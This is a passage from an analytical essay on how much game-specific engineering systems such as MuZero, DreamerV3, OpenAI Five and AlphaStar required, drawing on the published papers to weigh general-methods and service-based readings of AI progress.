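The six failures came from the same algorithm with the same settings. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to complete a long sequence of actions before earning any points. MuZero scored 0, and the tester scored 4,753.

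The tester is also a much lower standard than the champions MuZero's predecessors beat at Go. MuZero scored about 679,000 points in Asteroids, 14 times the tester's score. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) lists the human record as above 10.5 million in a table of Atari scores.

### What "without rules" means

DeepMind's announcement *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) is subtitled "Mastering Go, chess, shogi and Atari without rules". The claim is true of the search. AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves there and recognise the end of the game. MuZero's search does none of these things, so it can consider illegal moves at later steps and continue past checkmate. Illegal moves never occur in the games it learns from, so the network soon gives them almost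 no probability.

Outside its search, MuZero still depends on the real rules. A simulator runs every game it plays, computes the new position after each real move and determines who has won. The simulator also supplies the legal moves in the current position, and MuZero rules out all others before choosing its first simulated move. A person could similarly learn chess without reading the rulebook by playing on a computer that refuses illegal moves and announces the result, but a programmer would first have to code the rules into it.

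People also designed how each game's positions and moves are encoded. MuZero's input contains the last 8 positions in Go and shogi but the last 100 in chess, where it needs the longer history to predict draws correctly. The number fits the rule that a player may claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The dynamics function receives a chess move as 8 grids, 5 of them for pawn promotion, and a shogi move as 11 grids, 7 of them for putting captured pieces back on the board.

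Atari games need almost none of this work to be done game by game. All 57 share an encoding: the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions, each chosen from the console's 18. The games run in a standard package, the Arcade Learning Environment. Years before MuZero, its builders wrote the code that reads each game's score from the console's memory, and every research group has reused it since. Adding another Atari game took DeepMind very little effort, partly because other people had already done the per-game engineering.

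Several settings differ between board games and Atari:

| Setting | Board games | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations per move | 800 | 50 |
| Value target | Final result | Ten rewards plus an estimate |
| Reward prediction | Left out | Included |
| Discount | None | 0.997 |
| Error measure for values | Squared error | Cross-entropy, which was more stable |
| Choice of training examples | Uniform | Favours moments with large errors |
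| TPUs for each game | 1,016 | 40 |

Schrittwieser and colleagues took several of their choices for Atari from earlier work, including R2D2. They describe no differences in settings between Atari games, so the settings were adjusted once for all of them.

The last row also shows that DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so MuZero is 60 players rather than one. The network that learned Ms. Pac-Man, for example, had learned nothing about Pong. Each Atari run took 12 hours on 40 TPUs, or 480 TPU-hours.

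### Learning from two hours of play

MuZero's best Atari results took 20 billion frames of each game, more than ten years of continuous play. That is practical in a very fast simulator, but much less so for a robot. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) allowed their programs only 400,000 frames, about two hours, in each of 26 games. Under that limit, their version of MuZero had a mean score of 56% and a median of 23%.

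EfficientZero makes three changes to MuZero. The first trains the dynamics function to predict the hidden state that the representation function produces from the next real screen. This gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step, where MuZero had little more than a reward and a value. The second predicts the total points over several steps, because it's easier to predict that a Pong player will miss the ball than to predict in which frame. The third reruns the search on positions from old games with the current network, so that the value targets don't become outdated.

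| Version, after two hours of play | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| Without the first change | 88% | 34% |
| Without the second | 148% | 55% |
| Without the third | 147% | 84% |
| MuZero | 56% | 23% |

EfficientZero beat the human tester in 14 of the 26 games. None of its changes to MuZero is specific to one game, so anyone can use the same method on a new Atari game.

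Robot control exposed a different limit, because a joint can turn by any amount but MuZero's search needs a list of separate actions. Ye and colleagues gave each joint five possible settings. Two joints then have 25 combinations, which a search can handle, but six have 15,625. They therefore tested only three simple control tasks. DeepMind had already worked on extending MuZero to arbitrary action spaces, and *EfficientZero V2* (2024) covers both discrete and continuous control.

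### Dice and opponents

Dice caused a deeper problem because MuZero's dynamics function returns only one next state for each action. This works in chess but not in backgammon, where the next state also depends on the roll. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022) describes Stochastic MuZero, the version DeepMind built to handle this.

Stochastic MuZero splits each step in two. The player's action leads to an "afterstate", such as the backgammon board after a move and before the next roll, and chance then determines the next state. The search chooses players' actions with its usual formula and samples chance outcomes from probabilities the network has learned. DeepMind had to add two functions to the model, a term to the training loss, and another network that identifies chance outcomes from later observations.

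The program had no built-in knowledge of dice, but in backgammon it learned a distribution with 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. In Go it learned that each move has only one chance outcome, and it played as well as MuZero did. In the puzzle game 2048 it beat the best earlier programs, which used the game's simulator in their search. In backgammon it used a much smaller search than GNU Backgammon's strongest setting, which examines several million positions a move, and still beat it.

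Moving to games of chance therefore took new research as well as new settings. But the new version still plays the old games, and the next dice game should need no more research. Each new kind of game has tended to raise F, the shared term in total effort, and leave the marginal terms low.

MuZero's results in chess also depended on learning from both sides of the board. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021) tested "single-player chess", in which the program learns only from its own side's perspective and treats the opponent as part of the environment. MuZero's performance collapsed. Its model predicts a single outcome, so it can't represent well an opponent who might reply in several ways. This isn't a problem in self-play, because the search chooses both players' moves. The paper's own method, which models several possible outcomes, played single-player chess as well as MuZero plays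 the ordinary game. Schrittwieser and colleagues left aside games with hidden cards in 2019, and DeepMind later built another system, Student of Games, that could handle them.

### DreamerV3 and the single configuration

The strongest claim of generality in this line of work is for DreamerV3, an algorithm from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) report that it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. They write that when an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm is moved to a sufficiently new kind of task, such as from video games to robotics, just adjusting its settings takes substantial effort, expertise and computing.

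Like MuZero, DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment. One network compresses what the player sees and predicts what comes next. A second, the actor, is trained on simulated sequences of about 15 steps generated with this model, and a third, the critic, estimates how well those sequences will turn out. During play, the actor chooses actions directly, without the search that MuZero uses. Unlike MuZero's model, DreamerV3's also has to reconstruct the screen image, and most of its performance depends on this.

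Much of the design deals with differences of scale between tasks. Drexler's report used such differences to show developers at work, since DeepMind's researchers had to rescale the rewards for each Atari game. DreamerV3 instead passes large quantities through a fixed function,

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

which turns a reward of 1 into 0.69 and a reward of 10,000 into 9.21. The ratio between them falls from 10,000 to about 13, and nobody has to look at the game first. DreamerV3 also divides its expected returns by the range they usually span, but never by less than 1, so that it doesn't magnify noise in tasks where rewards are rare.

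These techniques took several years to develop. The first Dreamer could handle only continuous control, and the second reached human level on Atari. Hafner and colleagues removed the third version's techniques one at a time and found that each was critical for some tasks and made no difference to others. So the single configuration is partly a collection of fixes for problems that particular tasks had revealed. This fits Hanson's expectation that broader systems need more structure, although people have to build that structure only once.

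"Single configuration" is nearly literal. About 25 settings, including the learning rate, are the same everywhere, but the 2023 version of the paper shows that a few others vary:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Replay ratio | Network size | Actions repeated for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft | 1 | 32 | 200 million | 1 frame |
| Atari, 200 million frames | 57 | 32 | 200 million | 4 frames |
| Atari, 400,000 frames | 26 | 128 | 200 million | 4 frames |
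| BSuite (small diagnostic tasks) | 23 | 1,024 | 200 million | 1 step |
| Robot control from images | 20 | 512 | 12 million | 2 steps |

The replay ratio is the number of steps the program trains on for each new step it collects. Hafner and colleagues set it according to how much play each benchmark allows. They chose the small network for robot control because it did as well as the large one and ran faster. These choices take little time, and neither requires knowing how to play.

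DreamerV3 did better than MuZero on Atari at 200 million frames with a fraction of the computing, but the 150 tasks it was tested on include no board games, leaving out Go and chess, where search helps most. EfficientZero still had the best published result on the two-hour Atari test, although Hafner and colleagues consider the comparison difficult because EfficientZero restarted levels early.

Minecraft is the most informative of the tasks, because training took too long for the researchers to tune the algorithm to it. The player has to find a diamond in a new, randomly generated world each time. With default settings, every DreamerV3 run found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, using one GPU for nine days. An earlier system, VPT, had needed recordings of human play and 720 GPUs for nine days. Even at the end of training, DreamerV3 found diamonds in only 0.4% of its attempts.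 Expert humans take 20 to 30 minutes to find one, according to Scientific American (2025).

The game needed more attention than the algorithm. Hafner and colleagues started from MineRL, an existing package for Minecraft research, which already had simplified commands for crafting. They played the game to look for faults, removed a rule that ended attempts before the player could pick up the diamond, and made the jump key stay down long enough to work. They also adopted an easier setting for breaking blocks. The list of rewarded items came from a MineRL competition, and each of its 12 items, from a log to the diamond, earned one point. These are shaped rewards, like the ones OpenAI used in Dota 2. DreamerV3 learned "without human data", as the paper says, but it still relied on human knowledge of Minecraft, because whoever chose the rewards knew how to get a diamond.

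Its successor, Dreamer 4, learns a model from video and then practises inside it (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). According to the project's web page, it was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from data recorded beforehand. Such a method could remove the need to run the real game during training, but somebody must first record enough play.

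### What other researchers had to change

A better test of how far an algorithm carries over is what happens when people other than its inventors use it. DeepMind published pseudocode for MuZero but no working implementation, and Hafner and colleagues say its several complex components make it hard to reproduce. They released DreamerV3's code, and others have built on it. *Self-supervised Hierarchical Visual Reasoning with World Model* (2026) reports that one successor, ResDreamer, starts from that code and runs on a single consumer graphics card.

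Researchers who changed the algorithm often kept most of its settings. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) describes a variant with the same settings as DreamerV3 except where noted, though the replay ratio is 512 for robot control and 32 for a set of 3D mazes and similar tasks. The variant in *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) needed more adjustment, with different learning rates for parts of the network to keep training stable, but it otherwise kept the defaults of a large DreamerV3 model. The fixed settings seem specific to the exact algorithm that Hafner's team tested, and changing that algorithm can make tuning necessary again.

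Two groups applied DreamerV3 to practical control problems. In *Flying on Imagination* (2026), researchers training a small drone to navigate tuned four settings once for the new field, then found that they could use the same configuration in all their flight environments. In *Single-agent Reinforcement Learning Model for Regional Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2025), a group working on traffic lights chose DreamerV3 over PPO partly because it needs "only two knobs", the training ratio and the model size.

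MuZero's generality has little value to people who already have a good simulator. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) explains that MuZero can plan without one, but uses AlphaZero's approach because all its environments come with fast code for computing the next state.

### From games to video compression

DeepMind applied MuZero to a commercial problem, compressing video for streaming. An encoder has to decide how coarsely to store each part of a video. If it uses too much data on an early scene, it has too little left for a later one. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mankowitz, Broshear and colleagues (2022) trained MuZero to make these decisions for libvpx, an open-source encoder that popular video services use. The files MuZero produced were on average 6.28% smaller than those from libvpx's own method at the same picture quality.

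The planning method carried over because choosing one compression setting after another resembles choosing moves, but the goal did not carry over. The system has to maximise quality without exceeding a target size, which is much harder for some videos than for others. Existing methods for learning under such a limit coped badly with this variation, so the team invented a reward based on the system competing with itself. Defining a win, which the rules do in Go, was a research problem here, and solving it took people who understood both video and reinforcement learning.

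### Two readings of the same algorithms

The 57 Atari games are the best evidence so far for the general-methods reading. Once MuZero worked on Atari, DeepMind could train a player for each game without giving it any instructions about that game. Training a player for another game in the Arcade Learning Environment requires little more than the game's name and computing time. Hanson expected that AI would need many separate components to adapt to each domain, but MuZero covered dozens of games with one. DreamerV3 extends this to robot control and Minecraft, and Sutton would point out that its performance also rises predictably with larger networks and more training.

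Somebody who holds the service reading can accept all of this and describe the algorithm as a reusable component that makes narrow players on request, much like Drexler's learning kernel. A person chooses the game, runs the training and receives a network that plays only that game. On this view, MuZero was a better way to produce players, and each of the 60 it produced was as narrow as AlphaGo.

The reply is right about the products, but the small amount of engineering done for each game still somewhat favours the general-methods reading. It does so less than the number of games suggests, because the Atari games share a console, a screen format and a package that other people had prepared. Success on them is closer to one successful move into a new family of games than to 57 independent ones.

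Three observations would separate the two readings better than further evidence of low effort.

One question is whether learning many games reduces the practice needed to learn the next. Suppose a single network had learned 57 games and needed a tenth of the usual practice to learn the 58th. Training a fresh specialist each time would then be wasteful, and Drexler's claim that products stay narrow would be hard to defend. If the shared network learned no faster than a fresh one, or played worse, his argument from specialisation would be stronger. Hafner and colleagues name a single world model across domains as a direction for future research. DeepMind's Gato had already learned many tasks with one network, but it learned by imitating experts, so it needed recordings of expert play. Separate training was still normal in October 2026, when *Understanding the limits of latent world models*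 (2026) compared DreamerV3 with two other algorithms and trained new models for every environment. That is weak evidence about what would work best, because separate models also make a cleaner experiment.

Another open question is how people divide their time when they apply an algorithm to a game its designers have never seen. An independent group could pick such a game, fix all the settings in advance, and record the hours people spend on the simulator, the encoding, the reward and the algorithm itself. Many hours on the algorithm would count against the general-methods reading. If nearly all the hours went into the other three items, that reading would hold for learning but not for the engineering as a whole. The closest existing test is Minecraft, where the reported work was on the game's interface and reward, but nobody published the hours, and the algorithm's inventors did the work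 themselves.

Drexler predicted that no single algorithm would become the best at everything, and so far he is right about this line of work. DreamerV3 has beaten many algorithms tuned for particular tasks, but it has no published result in Go, and the leading open-source Go program, KataGo, still uses search and features made for Go.

### How far the algorithm carries over

One algorithm carries over to a new game with almost no extra work when the game belongs to a family the algorithm already handles and somebody has provided a simulator with a standard interface. Moving to another family takes more work. DeepMind changed about half a dozen settings to go from board games to Atari, and had to redesign the model to go from Go to backgammon. That redesign became part of the shared method, so it is already available for later games of chance.

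Each new task requires work on the simulator, the encoding of observations and actions, and the reward. This work is small in chess, where the rulebook settles all three, and in Atari, where other researchers had already settled them. It made up much of the reported adaptation for Minecraft and video compression, even though the learning algorithm needed no tuning for Minecraft and kept its planning method for video compression.

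## Whether the work returns in complex video games: OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

An Atari game keeps a running score and offers at most 18 actions. Dota 2 and StarCraft II hide much of the map, offer thousands of actions or more at each step, and produce a winner only after thousands of decisions. In 2019 OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II. Both companies used learning methods that would suit many games, but each also did a great deal of work specific to its one game.

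### What OpenAI built around Dota 2

Each side in Dota 2 has five players, and each player controls one hero. A team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the enemy's base, usually after about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five ran a separate copy of the same network for each of its five heroes.

About half of the roughly 16,000 numbers given to each copy described units on the map. Each of up to 189 units had 43 numbers, including its position, speed and recent health. Berner and colleagues say they used these numbers instead of the picture on the screen because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computing they needed.

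The network acted by picking a type of action, a target unit, a nearby point and a short delay. That gives 30 × 189 × 81 × 4, or about 1.8 million, combinations, most of which make no sense at any given moment. In the games against Team OG, a hero had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions available on average, depending on the hero. Hand-written filters removed impossible actions, such as casting a spell that was still recharging. The team also gave teleporting its own output for choosing a target. Players teleport rarely, so with a shared output the network would have learned mostly from the much more common decisions made in fights and little about teleporting.

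Connecting the network to the game took substantial engineering of its own. OpenAI loaded a helper program into Dota 2 through a debugger so that other machines could send actions and receive the game's state. Reading that state through the game's scripting functions was slow, so Valve, the game's developer, worked with OpenAI to add a faster method.

Hand-written rules still controlled some of OpenAI Five's play when it beat the champions. They set the order in which heroes bought items and improved their abilities, determined which items a hero kept ready for use, and steered the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop. The team had started with a small set of learned actions and replaced more of the rules as the project went on. Each replacement raised the level the system could eventually reach, but it took engineering time and could disrupt learning. The network might try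 a new action a few times, do badly, and never use it again. Berner and colleagues think that removing the remaining rules would have made the system stronger, but they saw no reason to do so once it was superhuman.

The team also left out four items that let a player control several units at once, because supporting them would have added technical complexity. The limit of 17 heroes seems to have had little to do with training speed. In a small experiment, early training with 80 heroes ran only about 20% slower than with 17, though the gap might widen later.

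### A reward designed by people who knew the game

OpenAI Five's reward covered 21 kinds of event, including winning. The team wrote the list at the start and afterwards made only minor changes when the game changed.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 |
| Own hero dies | −1 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 |

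The reward for killing an enemy is negative (−0.6) because a kill also brings gold and experience, which the list already rewards heavily. The penalty reduces the total to a sensible size. Choosing that number required knowing how much gold and experience a kill brings in Dota 2.

Two adjustments dealt with features of the game. Heroes become much more powerful as a game goes on, so late events would have dominated the learning. The team therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. The other adjustment, called team spirit, set how far heroes shared their rewards:

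r = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1 and the other four earn nothing. With τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 and each of the others receives 0.06. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. A low τ helps at first because each hero gets clearer feedback about its own actions. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training so that the heroes would learn to play for the team.

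Berner and colleagues also trained a small version on wins and losses alone. It reached 155 on a skill scale where random play scores 0, a hand-written program scores about 100, and the version that beat OG scores 254. It learned much more slowly than a version trained with the full list of rewards. The designed rewards therefore saved a lot of computing, but the experiment was too small to show whether a system without them could have become a champion. The team had added the penalty for being in the wrong part of the map, along with random assignments of heroes to areas, because the heroes kept moving around in a single group. A later test found that these additions made little difference.

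### Surgery

Valve kept changing Dota 2 while OpenAI Five was learning it, and OpenAI kept changing what the network could see and do. Normally a change to a network's inputs means training a new network. Doing that every two weeks was impractical, so OpenAI developed methods it called "surgery", which alter a trained network without losing its skill.

A tiny network shows the main idea. Suppose it scores the option of attacking from two inputs, the hero's own health at 0.8 and the enemy's at 0.5, with weights of 2 and −1:

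2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.1

The team now wants the network to see the time until the next rune, a bonus that heroes can pick up. That time currently stands at 0.6. The new input starts with a weight of zero:

2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.6 = 1.1

The score is the same as before whatever the rune timer shows, so the altered network plays exactly as the old one did. Training can still change the new weight, in proportion to its input. If the results of games favour a higher score here, an input of 0.6 and a step size of 0.1 raise the weight by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and from then on the timer affects the decision a little.

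New units inside the network start with outgoing weights of zero, so they don't change its output at first. Their incoming weights start at random values, because identical units would all change in the same way during training and never learn different things.

The method had limits. In August 2018 the team doubled the size of the network's memory, increasing the whole network from 44 million to 157 million adjustable numbers. Because a memory feeds back into itself, starting the new weights at zero would have left the new parts permanently identical. The team instead used small random weights, making them as large as it could without a noticeable loss of skill. It also couldn't easily remove anything through surgery, so it left obsolete inputs in the network and set them to constant values.

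The team usually phased in changes to the game or the available actions, gradually raising the share of training games that included the change from 0% to 100%. It did this because of an earlier attempt to let the network, instead of a script, decide when to buy a dead hero back into play. At first the network made this decision worse than the script had, and the rest of its strategy began adapting to teammates and opponents who misused the action.

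OpenAI performed over twenty surgeries in ten months. The most urgent came when the team adopted a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match with OG, the champions. Without surgery, OpenAI Five could not have played them on the current version.

The published log of successful surgeries and major changes also shows roughly where the work went. Of its 15 dated entries after the start of training, 14 changed what the network saw of the game, what it could do in the game, or the game itself. The other entry, a larger memory, has nothing to do with Dota 2.

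### Rerun: how much of the effort was exploration

OpenAI Five trained for 180 days spread over those ten months. By the match with OG, updating its network had taken 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is the output of a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. These updates made up about 30% of the cost, and most of the rest went on running the games and choosing moves.

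After the match, the team trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch, using the final versions of the game, inputs and network and changing none of them during training. Rerun took two months and 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of compute, and by the end it beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games.

150 / 770 ≈ 0.19

Someone who already had the finished design could therefore build a stronger player than OpenAI Five with about a fifth of the computing. OpenAI used the other four-fifths to train through earlier versions of the game and the design, including failed experiments. Since Rerun ended up stronger, matching OpenAI Five would have taken less than a fifth.

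Surgery still saved time overall. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting training after each of twenty major changes, at two months each time, would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though they would probably have made fewer changes. But the network modified through surgery levelled off at a lower skill than the one trained with the final design from the start.

Rerun measures only computing, not people's time. Its builders had already learned, through many mistakes, which inputs helped and how to set up the training. In the last few days before a tournament in August 2018, they searched by hand for better training settings, and then lost both games. They concluded that software should choose such settings, as Drexler had expected. For Rerun, they needed to change only four settings during training.

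Even so, the final design didn't transfer perfectly. One powerful item, the Divine Rapier, drops when its owner dies, and an enemy can pick it up. OpenAI Five first encountered the item late in training and handled it. Rerun had it available from the start, and Rerun's skill began to fall once its heroes used the item. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the item, skill kept rising.

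The saving in effort also applies only to Dota 2. Rerun shows that much of the work on the first system need not be repeated to build another player of the same game. A team moving to StarCraft II would need new inputs, actions and rewards, and would have to do much of that exploration again.

### How AlphaStar learned StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a player has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

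DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then 16,000 wins by much stronger players. This version ranked above 84% of human players before any reinforcement learning.

Human games continued to guide the training after that. A player who has learned to win with ground units will do worse at first with aircraft, because using them well takes a long series of correct decisions that random experiments would almost never produce. DeepMind therefore penalised the network whenever its choices moved away from those of the imitating network. In many training games it also gave the network extra reward for following the opening of a human game, meaning the first 20 units and buildings. In its final online games AlphaStar chose its own openings.

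Choosing opponents was another problem. Strategies in StarCraft II can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a system that plays only against itself can keep changing strategy without improving. DeepMind therefore trained a "league" of 12 networks at the same time. Three main agents, one for each race, trained to beat every other player. Three main exploiters played only against the main agents and trained to find their weaknesses. Six league exploiters trained to find strategies that no player in the league could beat. DeepMind added frozen copies of the networks during training, and the league grew to almost 900 players.

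Half of a main agent's games were against past players, and it met the difficult ones most often. If x is the agent's chance of beating a player, the league picked that player with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)ᵖ

where p sets how strongly to favour hard opponents. With p = 2 and three past players whom the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. It would then meet them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. It would never meet a player it always beat, so it wasted little time on easy wins.

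Each of AlphaStar's 12 networks trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days, for a total of about 405,000 TPU-hours across all 12. MuZero used 480 TPU-hours for an Atari game.

DeepMind entered the three main agents, each a separate network for one race, in the official online matchmaking system under anonymous names. They earned ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, all within Grandmaster, the highest league. Blizzard, the game's developer, had changed the set of maps a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind chose to play only on the four that AlphaStar had trained on rather than retrain it.

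### Testing the parts

DeepMind tested the parts of AlphaStar in a reduced setting with one map, only Protoss-against-Protoss games, and limited training. The ratings below share a scale on which the game's built-in "very easy" player scores 418 and its "elite" player scores 603.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from imitation | 1,020 |
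| Plus the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| Plus human openings | 1,540 |
| Plus main exploiters | 1,693 |
| Plus league exploiters | 1,824 |

Without human games, the system ended up weaker than the "very easy" player. This was the opposite of the result in Go that Yudkowsky had found so striking, where a network with no human data overtook one trained on human games within a day. The StarCraft II test shows that human data saved an enormous amount of training. Self-play might still have learned the game with more time, because DeepMind stopped each run after 10 billion steps.

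Starting from human play wasn't enough either. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation when nothing kept the network close to human play. It added 604 with the openings and the penalty for departing from human play. The human games were useful mainly because they kept the network's strategies varied as it improved.

The league made a smaller difference, 284 points, but it reduced a weakness that an average rating can hide. Self-play alone scored 1,519, close to the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and difficult past opponents. But its win rate against whichever earlier version beat it most often averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

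The network's design also mattered. A basic network trained by imitation never beat the elite computer player. Its win rate rose to 7% once it could choose when to act next, then to 36% with a component for picking units from a list, 71% with a Transformer, and 87% with a new way of combining the list of units with the map. None of these parts is specific to StarCraft II, and the Transformer came from work on language.

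### The dispute over speed and the camera

AlphaStar's first public results came from an earlier version, which beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each in December 2018. This version played only Protoss, on a single map. It saw at once everything visible to its units, while a human has to move a camera around the map. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's January announcement, reports that it averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional. DeepMind concluded that it had won through better decisions, not faster clicking, quicker reactions or its view of the map.

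Many StarCraft players disagreed. According to Boing Boing, a critic named Pietikäinen argued that AlphaStar played with superhuman speed and precision, and that DeepMind probably knew this. He suspected that AlphaStar had copied "spam clicking", or repeating needless commands, from human games and couldn't unlearn it, so DeepMind had to let it act at high speed. A summary of his analysis in the online discussion *Did AlphaStar just click faster* mentions five-second bursts of more than 1,000 actions a minute. One participant there thought the important question was whether bursts of useful actions had turned a game of strategy into a contest of unit control, and that the spam clicking was irrelevant.

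In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) examined the recorded games. In the second game against MaNa, MaNa had a higher average speed than AlphaStar and a higher five-second peak (615 actions a minute to 495). But he reached that peak early on by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which achieved little, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle with precise, useful commands. In 15 games between professionals, speeds in combat usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute, and Korzekwa wasn't confident that anyone had exceeded 450 with combat commands alone. AlphaStar averaged over 500 for more than five seconds on six occasions. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won because of its speed, but he found this harder to establish than many critics assumed, since it depends on his own judgement of which commands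 belonged to a fight.

Five days after the announcement, DeepMind acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. By then MaNa had won a live game against a prototype that had to use a camera. The prototype had trained for only seven days, so its defeat doesn't show how much the full view had helped.

The version that played online later in 2019 had tighter limits. It used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, including camera movements, according to DeepMind's October announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019). DeepMind worked out the limits with Wünsch, who is also an author of the research paper. AlphaStar's peak speed in the online games was well below that of its human opponents. As Terran, for example, it peaked at 571 effective actions a minute, while the humans peaked at 873.

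AlphaStar still received a list of units instead of a picture, and that list included details a human must remember or work out, such as how soon an enemy can attack again. It could also select units anywhere on the map. Wünsch thought the new version felt fair and that a human could in theory match its good control.

Two of DeepMind's tests help show how much the interface mattered. Using the camera cut the imitating network's win rate against the elite computer player from 96% to 87%, so the full view did help. But removing the speed limit lowered the trained system's rating from 1,540 to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that a faster system spends its training on controlling units in battle and explores fewer strategies. The lower rating weakens the claim that AlphaStar could succeed only through speed, but it doesn't show that speed was unimportant in the December games, because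 the system that played them had trained with looser limits and could exploit them.

The ratings somewhat support the critics. AlphaStar's three online ratings were all below the 6,334 that DeepMind calculated for Wünsch, whom an earlier version had beaten 5–0 in December. But Wünsch played that match as Protoss rather than his usual Zerg, and the later system also had to learn all three races, so the limits may explain only part of the difference.

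The dispute shows that the interface, which is part of the per-game engineering, can change what a system has achieved. David Choi, a joint first author of the AlphaStar paper, devoted about half of his master's thesis, *AlphaStar* (2020), to interface design, which he calls an essential and under-explored part of AI research on games. An interface has to resemble the human one, allow everything the game allows, and suit a neural network. Some of the interface work made AlphaStar weaker, because it was meant to make the comparison with people fair. A team that wanted only the strongest possible player could leave out the camera, so AlphaStar's total engineering somewhat overstates the work needed for strong play.

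### What each company could reuse

Supporters of the general-methods reading can point to what both systems shared with other projects. OpenAI Five learned with PPO, a standard algorithm, and ran on Rapid, OpenAI's platform for spreading training over thousands of machines. OpenAI also used Rapid in its work on a robot hand, and Berner and colleagues cite that work as their source for the platform. Much of what the team learned about large-scale training was not specific to any game. For example, updating the network with data only a few minutes old slowed learning considerably, and using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. Berner and colleagues expect their methods to work for any two-team game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as long as hundreds of thousands of copies of the game can run at once.

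Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind make a similar case for AlphaStar, describing its learning algorithm, network components and league as usable elsewhere. They make two exceptions. Imitation needs a large collection of human games, and someone who knew StarCraft II had to decide which features of an opening to extract from those games. DeepMind and Blizzard released the StarCraft II interface in 2017, along with a large set of recorded games, for any researcher to use.

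The service reading draws on the rest of the work:

| Part | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | Used only to vary the items heroes bought in training | 971,000 recordings |
| Reward | 21 events | Winning, plus following human openings |
| Hand-written play | Abilities, items, courier | None |
| Opponents | Itself in 80% of games, older versions in 20% | A league of 12 networks and their past copies |
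| Limits on the game | 17 heroes, four items removed | Full rules, four maps |

Both teams had to help their systems find good strategies in games too long for trial and error alone. OpenAI wrote down what good players try to achieve, while DeepMind took this from recordings of their games. DeepMind's method requires less knowledge of the game from its builders, which may be why AlphaStar didn't need scripts. But it works only if thousands of people have already played the game well and someone has kept the recordings.

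Drexler's picture of development describes both projects well. OpenAI's purpose was to beat the champions, so it simplified the game and kept some scripts where a general solution would have taken too much work. Of the 25 people on the Dota 2 paper, 16 developed the first version, which played one against one, and 14, including several of the same people, extended it to five against five. Even this change within one game was a large project, though part of the effort went into surgery and other tools that OpenAI could reuse.

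### Did the work return?

The work returned, mostly outside the learning algorithm. Two years after AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind needed human games again for StarCraft II, and OpenAI needed designed rewards and scripts for Dota 2. Hanson expected broader problems to need more complicated combinations of parts, which fits these two systems better than it fits AlphaGo Zero.

Sutton would expect later systems to drop the additions, and the projects show small signs of this. OpenAI kept moving decisions from scripts to the network, found one of its designed rewards unnecessary, and could train a modest player on wins and losses alone. Rerun shows that repeating the training takes far fewer resources once a design exists, but it kept the same scripts and the same kind of designed rewards, so it removed none of the built-in knowledge of the game.

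A better test would be a later system that matched OpenAI Five or AlphaStar without such help. The evidence above stops in 2020, so it can't show whether anyone had built one by December 2026. The Generals.io agent of 2026, which needed neither human games nor designed rewards, is a partial substitute. Its game also hides much of the map but is far simpler than StarCraft II, and its builders still had to do game-specific work on the simulator and the training setup. This example suggests that teams can drop designed rewards and human data before they can drop the work of connecting a learning system to its game.

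## Whether hidden information and negotiation need specialised parts

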